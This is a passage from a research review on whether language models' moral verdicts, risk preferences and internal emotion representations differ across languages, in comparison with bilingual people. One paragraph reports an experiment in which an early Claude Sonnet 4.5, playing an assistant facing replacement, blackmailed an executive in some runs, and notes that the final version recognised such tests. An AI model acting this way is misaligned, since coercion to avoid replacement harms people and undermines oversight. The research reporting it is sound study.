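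Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, compared models in German, Czech, Arabic, Chinese and English. The models' moral biases differed between languages, but these differences did not necessarily match those between the languages' speakers. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024) used the Defining Issues Test, in which a person reads a dilemma and ranks the considerations that bear on it. Ranking general principles above self-interest or obedience to the law earns a higher score. GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 scored lower in Hindi and Swahili than in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese.

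Meltem Aksoy later tested models in eight languages with a moral foundations questionnaire, which measures how much weight someone gives to concerns such as harm, fairness, loyalty and authority. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, cite this work among studies in which models' agreement with people was inconsistent outside English and other well-represented languages.

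### What would count as a foreign language

If a model's nearest equivalent to an L1 is the language of most of its training text, its foreign languages are those with little training text, in which it performs measurably worse but can still follow the dilemma. Companies rarely publish how much text they used in each language, so researchers would have to rank a model's languages with questions unrelated to morality before looking at its moral answers. A company's home country is only a rough guide to its model's main language, because Chinese companies also train their models on a great deal of English.

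If a model shows a foreign language effect, it should accept more harm in its weaker languages, whichever they are. The language may instead serve as a cue to a culture, or the model may be less accurate in that language. These two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Test | Foreign language effect | Culture-specific answers | Lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese prompts, model stronger in English | Accepts more harm | Moves towards Chinese people's answers | Makes more errors |
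| English prompts, model stronger in Chinese | Accepts more harm | Moves towards English speakers' answers | Makes more errors |
| Footbridge and switch dilemmas | Changes mainly on the footbridge | Changes wherever the cultures differ | Changes on both |
| Questions with an obvious answer | No change | No change | Gets more of them wrong |

Questions about laws and public services are a clear case of the second kind. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), models from both American and Chinese companies assumed American institutions more often when the question was in English and Chinese institutions more often when it was in Chinese. If the pattern had depended on which language was weaker, the two groups of models should have differed.

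### The language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, asked 13 models to decide whether the narrator was in the wrong in a series of everyday conflicts. The conflicts came from 847 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and from 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese benchmark. In one case, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

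The verdict could have changed because the model understood the Chinese story differently or because it reasoned differently in Chinese. To separate the two, Li and his co-workers had nine of the models judge every dilemma under four conditions. These are the percentages of Reddit narrators that Ernie, Baidu's model, condemned:

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
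| Story in English | 54.9 | 33.7 |
| Story in Chinese | 57.4 | 30.9 |

Most studies compare only the top left cell with the bottom right. The other two cells show that changing the story's language moved Ernie's figure by less than 3 points on average, while changing the reasoning language moved it by about 24. Ernie is the extreme case; Claude Sonnet 4's four figures all lie between 40 and 45 percent.

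Across the nine models, changing the reasoning language shifted the share condemned by an average of 7.2 points on the Reddit posts, and changing the story's language shifted it by 3.5. On the Chinese dilemmas, the shifts were 6.9 and 3.3. Li and colleagues call this twice the variance, but the figures are average shifts, not variances. The factor of two is also rough, because the percentages they list for each model give different averages (11.3 and 7.2 points for the Reddit posts, 6.2 and 2.0 for the Chinese dilemmas), though the reasoning language still has the larger effect.

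Translating a Reddit post changed the verdict about 18 percent of the time, and so did changing the reasoning language. The changes caused by translation went both ways and largely cancelled out, but when the models reasoned in Chinese instead of English, about two-thirds of the changed verdicts went from guilty to not guilty. Reasoning in Chinese mainly made the models more lenient, and they gave much the same relative weight to harm, loyalty and other concerns in every condition.

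Human experiments can't easily separate the language of the story from the language of reasoning. The students in Costa's study read the footbridge dilemma and answered in the same language, and nobody knows which language they thought in. If an LX changes people's choices because they miss the force of the words, the shift should follow the language of the story, but if it does so because they lack the words for their reasons, the shift should follow the language in which they reason. A model can also judge one story under all four conditions without its earlier verdicts affecting later ones. However, its written reasoning may not be all that determines its answer.

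The instructions weaken the comparison further because they combine a language with a persona. To get Chinese reasoning, the researchers told each model that it was "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", and they used a matching sentence for English. Ernie's results suggest that the persona matters by itself. When given the Chinese dilemmas in Chinese, Ernie never followed the instruction to reason in English, yet it condemned 44 percent of narrators after that instruction and 32 percent after the Chinese one. It reasoned in the same language both times, so the difference must come from the instruction, or perhaps from the language of the short explanation that followed. Among the six models that nearly always followed the instructions, the reasoning language shifted verdicts by 5.2 points and the story's language by 3.5.

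Li and colleagues tried to remove the persona's influence by telling three models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would use in English. The models' verdicts still differed from their English ones, though less often. This test used only 30 stories, and Qwen and Claude each improved by one story.

### Chinese and Western models compared

The researchers liken the milder Chinese verdicts to the leniency of people who use a foreign language. This comparison has some support, since people find queue-jumping and selfish lies less wrong in an LX. But if Chinese makes models lenient because it is foreign to them, models from Chinese companies should be less affected, or milder in English. For the nine models that completed all four conditions, the table gives the average percentage of narrators condemned when story and reasoning were in the same language.

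| Models | Reddit, English | Reddit, Chinese | Chinese set, English | Chinese set, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese (DeepSeek, Ernie, GLM, Qwen) | 42.7 | 31.8 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Five Western (Claude, GPT-OSS, Grok, Magistral, Nemotron) | 36.8 | 32.5 | 30.4 | 30.5 |

The Chinese models became more lenient in Chinese, by 11 points on the Reddit posts and 8 on the Chinese dilemmas. The Western models shifted by 4 points on the Reddit posts and not at all on the Chinese dilemmas. If this were a foreign language effect, the Chinese models should have shifted less than the Western ones, because Chinese should be less foreign to them even if English is the strongest language of all nine models. With so few models, the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Ernie accounts for much of it, but the other three Chinese models still shifted by about 6 points on each set.

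Some of the Chinese verdicts look culture-specific. In one Reddit post, a woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with her, to stop showering together. A model reasoning in English judged her inconsiderate towards guests whose child was ill. In Chinese, it sided with her and mentioned that shared bathing "can cause awkwardness in Chinese family culture", although the post says nothing about China. But overall, the models' leniency in Chinese didn't bring their verdicts closer to those of Chinese people. The answers in the Chinese dataset blame the narrator half the time, and the Chinese models moved further from that figure when they worked in Chinese.

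### Hindi, Danish and other languages

A comparison of English and Chinese can't show whether a model's verdicts depend on how well it handles a language. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models in six languages. One of its sets of dilemmas has answers collected from speakers of each language. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with those answers, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

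Both moral disagreement and poor understanding can lower these scores, but the Hindi score is too low for disagreement to be a likely explanation. If half the correct answers were "permissible", a program that always gave that answer would score 0.33. Many of the models probably couldn't do the task in Hindi. Presenting dilemmas in the annotators' own language didn't help the models much. On dilemmas with answers from Chinese annotators, the models did best in Russian (0.51), with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. If Chinese had activated Chinese moral views, it should have come first.

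Farid and colleagues also used another model to identify the moral theories in explanations given by Qwen3.5-27B, one of the stronger models. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common kind in five of the languages, making up 38 to 56 percent of the total. In Hindi, reasoning from duties and rules was the most common. A foreign language effect should have made the model's reasoning most utilitarian in Hindi, the weakest language, but it was least utilitarian there.

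This is more surprising because Qwen's Hindi explanations were also shorter. Dias Costa thinks the argument from numbers is the one that remains when words are limited. If so, Qwen should have relied on it more in Hindi. The finding is only about how one model justified its verdicts, though, and a model that writes about duty may still choose the option that saves more people.

Vicario and colleagues covered many more languages with one small model, GPT-4o-mini. It rated 13 actions on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), in the languages that two international values surveys had used in each country. It gave cheating on taxes, dodging fares and taking bribes low scores almost everywhere, lower than the people surveyed did. A general loosening of norms in weaker languages should have raised these scores, although a small rise could go unnoticed when scores are so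 close to the minimum.

On abortion, divorce, homosexuality and similar matters, the model's ratings clustered around those of Western countries. The paper is inconsistent about whether this made the model stricter or more permissive than people elsewhere. On political violence, the model's ratings varied between countries more than people's did, and many fell near the middle of the scale. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the model interpreted the phrase differently in different languages, in which case the variation would reflect meaning rather than moral outlook.

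People who live with corrupt officials may write more forgivingly about bribery and tax evasion, and models could learn this attitude from their text. Powdthavee (2026) tested this idea in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, a preregistered study in which six leading models gave 48,128 ratings in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. When the questions openly named the bribe or the corrupt institution, the ratings differed between languages no more than they did for private matters such as deceiving a friend.

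In a second study, the dilemmas only hinted at the institutional problem, and the models' ratings varied more between languages than their ratings of private dilemmas did. On dilemmas about officials who exploit the public, for example, the models were stricter in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali. A foreign language effect could also produce this contrast if models are weaker in Hindi and Bengali, but it should then have appeared in the private dilemmas too, where ratings varied less between languages.

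The evidence for the cultural explanation is also weak. The main planned comparison, between hinted and open wording, was not quite statistically significant. The correlation between moral differences and differences in institutional quality was only 0.16, which could easily be chance. The result looked stronger without Chinese, but Powdthavee tried excluding it only after seeing the data.

### Lotteries in English and Chinese

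Choices about risk allow a more direct check for lost accuracy, because researchers can compare a model's choices with those of the people it is supposed to imitate. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, used data from 997 people in Hong Kong and 145 in Nanjing who had chosen between lotteries. They gave GPT-4o and o1-mini each person's city, age, gender, education and income, and asked for that person's choices, in both English and Chinese.

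They summarised the choices with a standard formula for how much someone values an amount of money *x*:

U(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

The number *r* measures aversion to risk. When *r* is zero, a person cares only about the average payoff. The higher *r* is, the more they will give up for certainty.

| City and model | People | Model, English | Model, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, GPT-4o | 0.765 | 1.620 | 1.654 |
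| Hong Kong, o1-mini | 0.765 | 0.509 | 0.390 |
| Nanjing, GPT-4o | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.951 |
| Nanjing, o1-mini | 0.130 | 0.229 | 0.250 |

By this formula, a typical person in the Nanjing sample would accept about 940 yuan instead of a coin toss that pays either 2,000 or 50 yuan. GPT-4o's imitation of that person would accept about 780 yuan when prompted in English and only 340 when prompted in Chinese. Chinese prompts increased the error in all four cases, though only slightly in two.

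Keysar's volunteers accepted more bets in a foreign language. If Chinese is the weaker language of these two OpenAI models, a similar effect should have made them bolder in Chinese, but they became more cautious in three cases out of four. The cultural explanation also fails, because using Chinese should have brought the models' imitations closer to people in Hong Kong and Nanjing. Instead, the models were worse at the task in Chinese, both where they had been too cautious in English and where they had been too bold, as o1-mini was for Hong Kong.

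The language of a prompt can also change a model's choices without an obvious pattern. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked six models whether sums between 10 cents and 1,000 euros were worth an inconvenience such as lost time. Switching from English to another language changed their decisions more than any other alteration to the prompt, even for Llama, which hardly reacted to the others. Differences in the cost of living between countries did not clearly explain the changes.

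### The footbridge problem for models

The evidence so far is against a foreign language effect in models, but none of it comes from the dilemma in which the human effect is clearest, whether to push a man off a bridge to save others. The largest multilingual test of trolley problems, *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), used cases from the Moral Machine experiment, in which a driverless car must hit one group of people or another. This choice is closer to pulling a switch to divert a trolley than to pushing the man, and language makes little difference to people's answers about the switch.

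*Language-dependent Moral Basis of Large Language Models in a Trolley Dilemma*, a smaller study by Baltsat, Kapitonov and Popov, included models whose strongest language may not be English. They report a correlation of 0.67 between people's choices and those of the Russian model YaGPT when it was prompted in Russian, compared with 0.18 for Microsoft's Phi-3.1 in English. They attribute the gap to the language of the training text, but the figures come from two different models. Testing for a foreign language effect requires comparing the same model's choices in a stronger and a weaker language.

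The footbridge dilemma is awkward to use because many models give the same answer nearly every time. According to *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), GPT-4o refused to push the man in 97 to 100 percent of runs on each of four wordings. A language could somewhat weaken the rule against killing for such a model without changing any of its answers. A shift would be easier to detect in OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and agreed to push in 43 to 71 percent of runs on one of the wordings. But these models are also sensitive to trivial changes. Reversing the order of "yes" and "no" in another wording reduced the share of runs in which o3 gave neither answer from 55 to 28 percent. The effect of language on people's answers is probably only several percentage points, so a difference between two languages in a model would mean little unless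 it held up across many wordings.

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) compared ChatGPT and Claude with Persian speakers who had answered the same dilemmas in their own language or a foreign one. Both models refused to push the man. The researchers did not compare the models' answers across languages, so the study can't show whether language would have changed them. Among the Persian speakers, 37 percent were willing to push him in Persian and 35 percent in English, so their answers did not shift in the expected direction.

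## Emotion representations inside models in English, Chinese and other languages

A model may answer differently in two languages because its emotion concepts differ, because of a poor translation, or because it tends to write more in English. Researchers can examine the concepts more directly by recording the model's internal activity. If "anger" and its Chinese counterpart produce unrelated patterns, the model might have a separate set of emotion concepts for each language. If the patterns are nearly the same, the differences in its answers probably arise elsewhere, for example when it turns a shared concept into words.

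A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a few dozen layers of calculation. After each layer, several thousand numbers represent each token. A single number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so researchers tend to look for patterns across many numbers.

### Counting the features that English and Chinese share

One tool for finding such patterns is a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that converts the model's numbers into a much longer list of "features". In training, it learns to reconstruct the original numbers while keeping nearly all the features at zero. Because only a few features can be active at a time, each tends to stand for something a person can recognise, such as apologies or legal language, and is usually easier to interpret than the original numbers.

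Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, applied ready-made autoencoders to Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3. For the English word "joy", they worked as follows:

1. They collected words that people connect with "joy" from a large study in which volunteers had written down three associations for each cue word.
2. They gave the model each word and recorded which features became active.
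3. They kept up to ten words whose features most resembled those of "joy".
4. They put every feature that any of these words activated into the set for joy.

They did this for 26 emotions and merged the sets into an English "emotion space", then built a Chinese one from Chinese words and Chinese speakers' associations. In one Gemma autoencoder with 16,384 features, the English space contained 8,249 features and the Chinese space 7,947, with 5,662 in both.

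Two sets this large would overlap considerably even if they had nothing to do with each other. The English space contains just over half of all the features, so by chance it should also contain just over half of the Chinese ones:

7,947 × 8,249 / 16,384 ≈ 4,001

The actual overlap is about 1.4 times as large. The table gives the same comparison for other layers and autoencoders.

| Model and layer | All features | English | Chinese | Shared | Expected by chance |
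|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 9 | 16,384 | 8,249 | 7,947 | 5,662 | 4,001 |
| Gemma, layer 9 | 131,072 | 17,252 | 17,899 | 6,854 | 2,356 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | 16,384 | 4,595 | 3,789 | 2,899 | 1,063 |
| Gemma, layer 31 | 16,384 | 2,437 | 1,252 | 754 | 186 |
| Llama, layer 7 | 32,768 | 10,573 | 11,723 | 7,860 | 3,783 |
| Llama, layer 7 | 131,072 | 13,107 | 16,886 | 6,991 | 1,689 |

(The paper's own table labels the larger Gemma autoencoder "32k", but its methods section gives 131,072 features. With 32,768, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 9,400, well above the actual 6,854, so the larger number is almost certainly right.)

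The overlap exceeds chance in every row, but the chance calculation assumes that all features are equally likely to appear. Some probably respond to almost any single word, so they would appear in both spaces whatever the topic. A set that contains half of the autoencoder's features is unlikely to be specific to emotion. A better baseline would be the overlap between English and Chinese words for an unrelated topic, such as kitchen tools. It would also help to know whether English joy shares more features with Chinese joy than with Chinese anger. For a single emotion, the average English set had about 1,277 features and the average Chinese set 1,353. They had 485 in common where chance predicts roughly 105, which is a much larger excess, although features that respond to any word would inflate it too.

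The measured overlap between a model's emotion features in different languages also depends on the size of the autoencoder, so no single percentage can describe it. At layer 9 of Gemma, the share of English features that also appear in Chinese is 69 percent with the smaller autoencoder and 40 percent with the larger one. A larger autoencoder can divide a broad feature into several narrow ones, some of which may respond to only one language.

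Some of the differences may also come from word choice. The Chinese label for "entrapment" was *xianjing*, which means "trap", and the label for "disgust" was *yanfan*, which is closer to "fed up". Even a model with identical concepts in both languages should activate different features for those pairs.

### Predicting how people rate words

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the features correspond to how people feel about words. They used existing ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words for valence (how pleasant a word is) and arousal (how stirring it is). They trained a statistical model to predict the ratings from the features each word activated, then tested it on words not used in training.

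The program did about as well with the features that English and Chinese shared as with all the features, but significantly worse with those in neither emotion space. The size of the sets can't explain this, at least for Gemma's layer 9 with the smaller autoencoder, where 5,850 features fell outside both spaces and 5,662 were shared. But the outside features are by definition those that none of the several hundred emotion words activated. Many of them may seldom respond to single words, and if so, they would be poor predictors of anything about a word, including its length.

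The comparison with all the features is more informative. If Gemma and Llama represented pleasantness separately in each language, leaving out the features found in only one emotion space should have made the predictions worse. But valence and arousal are coarse measures. Shame and anger are both unpleasant, so a model could use the same features for unpleasantness in English and Japanese and still connect an insult with anger in one language and shame in the other.

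A program trained on English words predicted Chinese ratings less well than English ones, and the same was true in reverse. This could happen even if the model's features were the same in both languages, because people's ratings differ too. If English and Chinese speakers' ratings of translated words correlated at 0.8, a program that reproduced the English ratings perfectly would score only 0.8 on the Chinese ones. Scores across languages should therefore be judged against the correlation between the two groups' ratings.

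### Detecting emotion in five languages

Another way to compare languages is to extract a pattern in one and test whether it works in another. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, did this with English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They showed a model five sentences with the emotions labelled and recorded its activity in 20 attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. They averaged each head's activity over many such prompts and added up the 20 averages to get a function vector. When they added this vector to the model's activity on a new sentence, the model behaved somewhat as if it had just seen the examples.

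On German sentences, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 16.9 out of 100 without a vector, 41.9 with the German vector and 44.1 with the English one. The score accounts for both missed emotions and false alarms. The researchers then made the task harder by adding irrelevant options, such as colours and nations, to the prompt. For the sentence "My heart dropped and I just replied 'No,'" the model output "yellow" without a vector and "fear" with one. In this version, a Spanish vector raised its score on English sentences from 0.6 to 50.2.

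The vectors from the five languages were also very similar. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the similarity between any two was 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3-8B and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B.

We can learn little about individual emotions from these figures, because the vector carries an instruction, roughly "name the emotion in this sentence", that is the same for fear and joy. The numbers may also be high partly because Xue and colleagues used the same heads for every language and did not subtract the activity that these heads produce in any task. A vector for naming the capital of a country might therefore be quite similar to the emotion vectors. The transfer between languages is better evidence, since a German vector could hardly help with Chinese sentences unless the model represented the task in much the same way in both languages.

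Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, compared individual emotions. They took artificial data in which the same neutral sentences had been reworded to express different emotions, and found the directions in a model's activity that separated those emotions. They then looked for the same directions in text by human writers, including English tweets, Spanish tweets, Hindi short stories, Italian comments, French texts for children and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In Llama 3.1 before post-training, the average similarity was 0.84 for both English and the other languages. After post-training, it was 0.93 for English and 0.94 for the others. OLMo 2 had the largest gap, with 0.88 for English and 0.83 for the others.

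They also trained a small module that changed how the models interpreted a text. Llama named the target emotion for 9 percent of the English texts before the change and 83 percent after it. For the other languages, the figures were 8 and 84 percent. Mistral's small model Ministral reached 91 percent in English but 79 percent in the other languages. The figures for the other languages are averages. The module worked very well in some of these languages but was much less effective in Hindi. The collections also differed in style and subject, so comparing English tweets with German drama is partly comparing genres.

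*Lost in Activations* (Singh, De Clercq and Lefever, 2026) found less sharing between languages when it examined single neurons in XLM-R, the multilingual model in which Havaldar and her colleagues had compared emotion words. The researchers recorded the 768 neurons in the model's second-to-last layer while it classified emotional sentences in Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian. About 15 percent of the emotion-sensitive neurons responded strongly to the same emotion in all four languages, and 35 percent did so in only one. Shared neurons were common for fear and joy and less common for love. The researchers connect this pattern with evidence that basic emotions vary less between cultures.

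The 15 percent figure probably understates the similarity. A neuron counted as shared only if its activity passed a fixed threshold in every language, so one that narrowly missed it in one of the four languages was excluded. Singh and colleagues also correlated the neurons' activity between languages, and found correlations of 0.94 for Dutch and Slovenian, 0.90 for Dutch and Japanese, and 0.77 for Dutch and Arabic. However, the model had learned the emotion task only from English sentences, which may have led it to handle other languages in the same way. It was also not very good at the task, scoring 0.35 out of 1 in Arabic and between 0.42 and 0.44 in the other languages. Some of the 111 neurons that responded only to Arabic may therefore reflect the model's weak performance in Arabic rather than anything particular to Arabic emotion.

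### Recognising an emotion and expressing one

All of these experiments concern how a model classifies words or other people's sentences. A model can label a message as angry and then write a patient reply. So even if a model recognises anger in the same way in two languages, it may not write angrily on the same occasions in both.

Sofroniew and colleagues found this difference inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about characters experiencing that emotion. They averaged the model's activity over the stories for each emotion, starting at the 50th token, when the emotion should have become apparent. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions and removed patterns that also varied in neutral text. This gave them a vector for each emotion, and they could measure how strongly it was present at any point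 in a conversation.

When a user wrote that AI made them nervous, the emotion vectors active at the end of the message differed from those active just before Claude's reply. The "loving" vector rose before the reply in all eight conversations of this kind. Activity just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional content better (correlation of 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message (0.59). In further tests, the model used nearly unrelated directions to represent the current speaker's emotion and the other person's emotion.

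The vectors also affected what the model did. The researchers tested this by steering, or adding a vector to the model's activity and seeing how its output changes. In one experiment, Claude chose repeatedly between pairs of activities, and the researchers used its choices to give each activity a rating like a chess player's. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

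In another experiment, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an AI assistant that learned from company emails that another system would replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs. (The final version recognised such tests too readily to be useful here.) Adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail substantially more common and adding the "calm" vector made it much rarer, so these vectors influence the model's behaviour as well as representing the mood of a text.

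The emotion words, conversations and company emails in these experiments were in English, so the results don't show whether the "desperate" vector would activate as strongly on the same emails in Korean. One small sign that the vectors are not tied to English words is that the five tokens the "surprised" vector made most likely included a Chinese character used in words for shock. A single character is weak evidence, but researchers could test this further by steering Claude with a vector from English stories while it writes in Chinese.

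Vectors from reading and vectors from writing may arrange the emotions differently. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) found that the two arrangements correlated at only 0.09 in one Mistral model and 0.36 in Llama 3.1. Technical choices may explain much of this disagreement. Even when the model was writing in both cases, changing details such as the number of prompts and the point at which the researcher recorded the activity also had a large effect. Until researchers can separate these causes, a vector from a reading task is an uncertain guide to how a model expresses an emotion, even within one language.

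### Steering models in other languages

Wu and colleagues steered what models wrote, though they tested this only in English. They combined the features most typical of an emotion (45 of the 986 for fear in one Gemma model) into a vector and used it to steer the models as they wrote sentences containing neutral words such as "conduct". The stronger the steering, the more often a separate classifier labeled the sentences as expressing the target emotion.

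The paper gives a few examples in Chinese. In one, Gemma was asked to imagine being an athlete who wins a match at the last moment. Without steering, it described excitement and relief. With steering towards sadness, it described feeling empty, with all joy and hope gone. In a less successful example, steering a Nobel Prize winner's happiness towards confusion produced loneliness and suffering instead. The paper is inconsistent about where the vectors for the Chinese examples came from. According to a note under the table, they came from the English emotion space, but according to another passage, each language had its own space. If the note is right, a vector derived from English produced the athlete's sadness in Chinese, which would be good evidence that the two languages share a concept of sadness in the model.

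A larger test across languages used a simpler distinction, between positive and negative. Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, took a list of words that people had rated as very pleasant or very unpleasant. They averaged a model's activity over the pleasant words and subtracted the average for the unpleasant ones. One vector came from English words alone and another from words in 11 languages. The models then continued neutral sentences such as "He turned on the computer" in each language. A continuation counted as a success if it had the intended tone and stayed in the right language. These are the percentages for Google's Gemma 3:

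| Language | English vector | Vector from 11 languages |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0 | 94.3 |
| German | 90.7 | 90.5 |
| Chinese | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| Japanese | 80.2 | 76.8 |
| Indonesian | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| Basque | 54.7 | 60.7 |
| Hausa | 54.6 | 58.9 |
| Javanese | 37.8 | 37.9 |
| Sundanese | 25.6 | 27.2 |

The English vector worked almost as well in German as in English. Adding words from other languages helped little, except in a few languages with less training text. In Qwen, the English vector worked better on Chinese than a mixed vector that included Chinese words (53 versus 48 percent). Laurent and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's specialisation in Chinese, but a specialised Chinese representation should have made a purely English vector less effective. The result looks more like evidence that Qwen uses much the same direction for good and bad in both languages.

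Many of the failures behind the low figures for Javanese and Sundanese came from difficulty in staying in the language, so the figures don't necessarily mean that the models had weaker concepts of good and bad in those languages. With the English vector, Gemma's continuations for Javanese had the intended tone 63 percent of the time, but only 66 percent of them were in Javanese.

### Shared concepts and English-centred processing

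Researchers have also studied how models handle multiple languages in general. According to Xue and colleagues' summary, some studies find that a model's languages partly share internal representations, and others find that these representations lean towards English. A model may do much of its reasoning in a shared form and switch to a particular language mainly in its last layers. If the shared form is close to English, a question in Japanese could activate the same concept of embarrassment, with the same associations, as a question in English. This might explain why the models that Dai and colleagues tested named embarrassment much less often than Japanese speakers did.

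The feature counts are only partly consistent with this picture, because they can suggest either more or less sharing in the later layers. In Gemma, with the smaller autoencoder, the share of English emotion features that are also Chinese falls from 69 percent at layer 9 to 63 percent at layer 20 and 31 percent at layer 31, as expected if the last layers are more specific to each language. But the spaces also become smaller in later layers, so less overlap would occur by chance. The overlap is 1.4 times the chance level at layer 9, 2.7 times at layer 20 and 4.1 times at layer 31.

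The counts don't clearly favour English either, because the larger feature set is English in Gemma but Chinese in Llama. At Gemma's layer 31, 60 percent of the Chinese features are also English features, while only 31 percent of the English features are also Chinese. At Llama's layer 23, with the smaller autoencoder, 47 percent of the English features and 37 percent of the Chinese features are shared.

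A model can represent concepts shared across languages while also representing which language it is using. The 2026 study *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* extracted a vector for each of 12 languages and added it to a model's activity on maths problems. Accuracy averaged 65.9 percent with the vector for the problem's own language, 63.6 percent with that of the most similar language and 62.4 percent with a random direction. The benefit is modest, and maths problems have little to do with emotion, but if a model represents which language it is using, that information could affect how it uses a shared concept of anger.

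Shared emotion concepts are compatible with a different emotion repertoire in each language. A Korean-English bilingual can understand shame and anger in the same way in both languages and still report shame more often in Korean. Jeong found that Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 arranged 21 emotions in much the same way (correlation 0.81) but behaved in opposite ways on tests of how readily they gave in to users and followed procedures. Similarly, one model could plausibly have similar emotion concepts in two languages but behave very differently in each.

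This would fit the results on advice, where models recommended confrontation less often in Korean and Japanese than in English. To test this, researchers would have to give a model the same quarrel in Korean and English and measure which emotion vectors become active before it replies. If the activity were similar but the advice differed, the difference would arise at a later stage of processing than the emotion concepts. If "guilty" were more active in Korean and "angry" in English, that would be much better evidence of two repertoires than the advice alone.

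### Looking for a measure of emotional resonance

Most comparisons so far measure the direction of a pattern, but emotional resonance concerns its strength, which the similarity scores ignore. If the sadness pattern in Hindi pointed the same way as in English but was half as large, the similarity would still be 1. A model could therefore respond much more weakly in some languages even when the scores are nearly equal across them.

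The nearest thing to a measure of strength comes from Laurent and colleagues, who calculated the length of the vector between unpleasant and pleasant words in several languages. A longer vector means that the model places good and bad words further apart. Chinese had the longest in Llama, at about 24, followed closely by English, while Javanese was below 5. In Qwen, the figures were about 1,150 for Chinese and below 200 for Javanese. In Gemma, English and Chinese were far above Javanese, which was at about 2,000. (The units differ between models, so only comparisons within a model are meaningful.)

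This is consistent with models having weaker emotional responses in languages with little training text. But Llama doesn't fit that explanation well, since its training text was mostly English and its Chinese vector was slightly longer than its English one. The word lists for other languages were also machine translations of the English list, with the English ratings carried over. If some Javanese words were mistranslated, or the model didn't know them, pleasant and unpleasant words would look more alike on average, so a shorter vector might reflect problems with vocabulary rather than weaker emotional resonance.

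Much of the length may also have little to do with emotion. When the researchers kept only the numbers that helped a classifier distinguish pleasant from unpleasant words, Gemma's peak length fell from over 10,000 to about 500. They give these reduced lengths for the English and mixed vectors but not for Javanese, so the more relevant comparison is missing. And if all of a model's activity is smaller in Javanese, the gap between pleasant and unpleasant words will be smaller too, even if emotion is just as strong relative to everything else.

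No published study seems to have measured how strongly models represent emotion when they read the same texts in different languages, while also checking that the models understood them. The method of Sofroniew and colleagues could be a good starting point. They wrote messages in which a user mentions taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol, and changed only the number. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, fear-related vectors became more active in the later layers. These messages would work well in other languages because the number needs no translation and any awkward wording would affect the safe and dangerous versions equally.

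Suppose that when the dose becomes dangerous, a fear vector's activity rises from 2 to 8 in English and from 1 to 4 in Swahili. The Swahili rise is half as large. But if the activity typically varies by 3 units on ordinary messages in English and by 1.5 in Swahili, both rises are twice the usual variation, so the responses are equally strong in relative terms. If the activity rose only from 1 to 2.5 in Swahili, the relative response would be half as strong as in English.

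The researchers would then ask the model, in each language, whether the dose was dangerous. If it answered equally well in both but the fear vector still rose less in Swahili, the result would resemble Barbara's experience of telling her children off in English. The researchers would have to build the vector from stories in both languages, since one built only from English stories might rise less in Swahili because it fitted Swahili text less well.

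## Which causes of the bilingual findings have counterparts in a model

If the Tylenol test showed a weaker fear response in Swahili than in English because the model had seen less Swahili text, training it on more should close the gap. Later training on Swahili would make little difference if the response was weaker because the model had learned English at some sensitive early stage. The comparison with bilinguals can support such predictions only if the gap has the same cause in bilinguals and in the model.

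In people, the likely causes usually occur together. The Polish speakers in *On Modality Effects in Bilingual Emotional Language Processing* had started English at school, at about nine, so the researchers could not tell whether the late start or the classroom explained the speakers' responses to emotional English. A model's developers decide how much text to use in each language, what kind and in what order, so they could vary one cause at a time.

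### Exposure and proficiency

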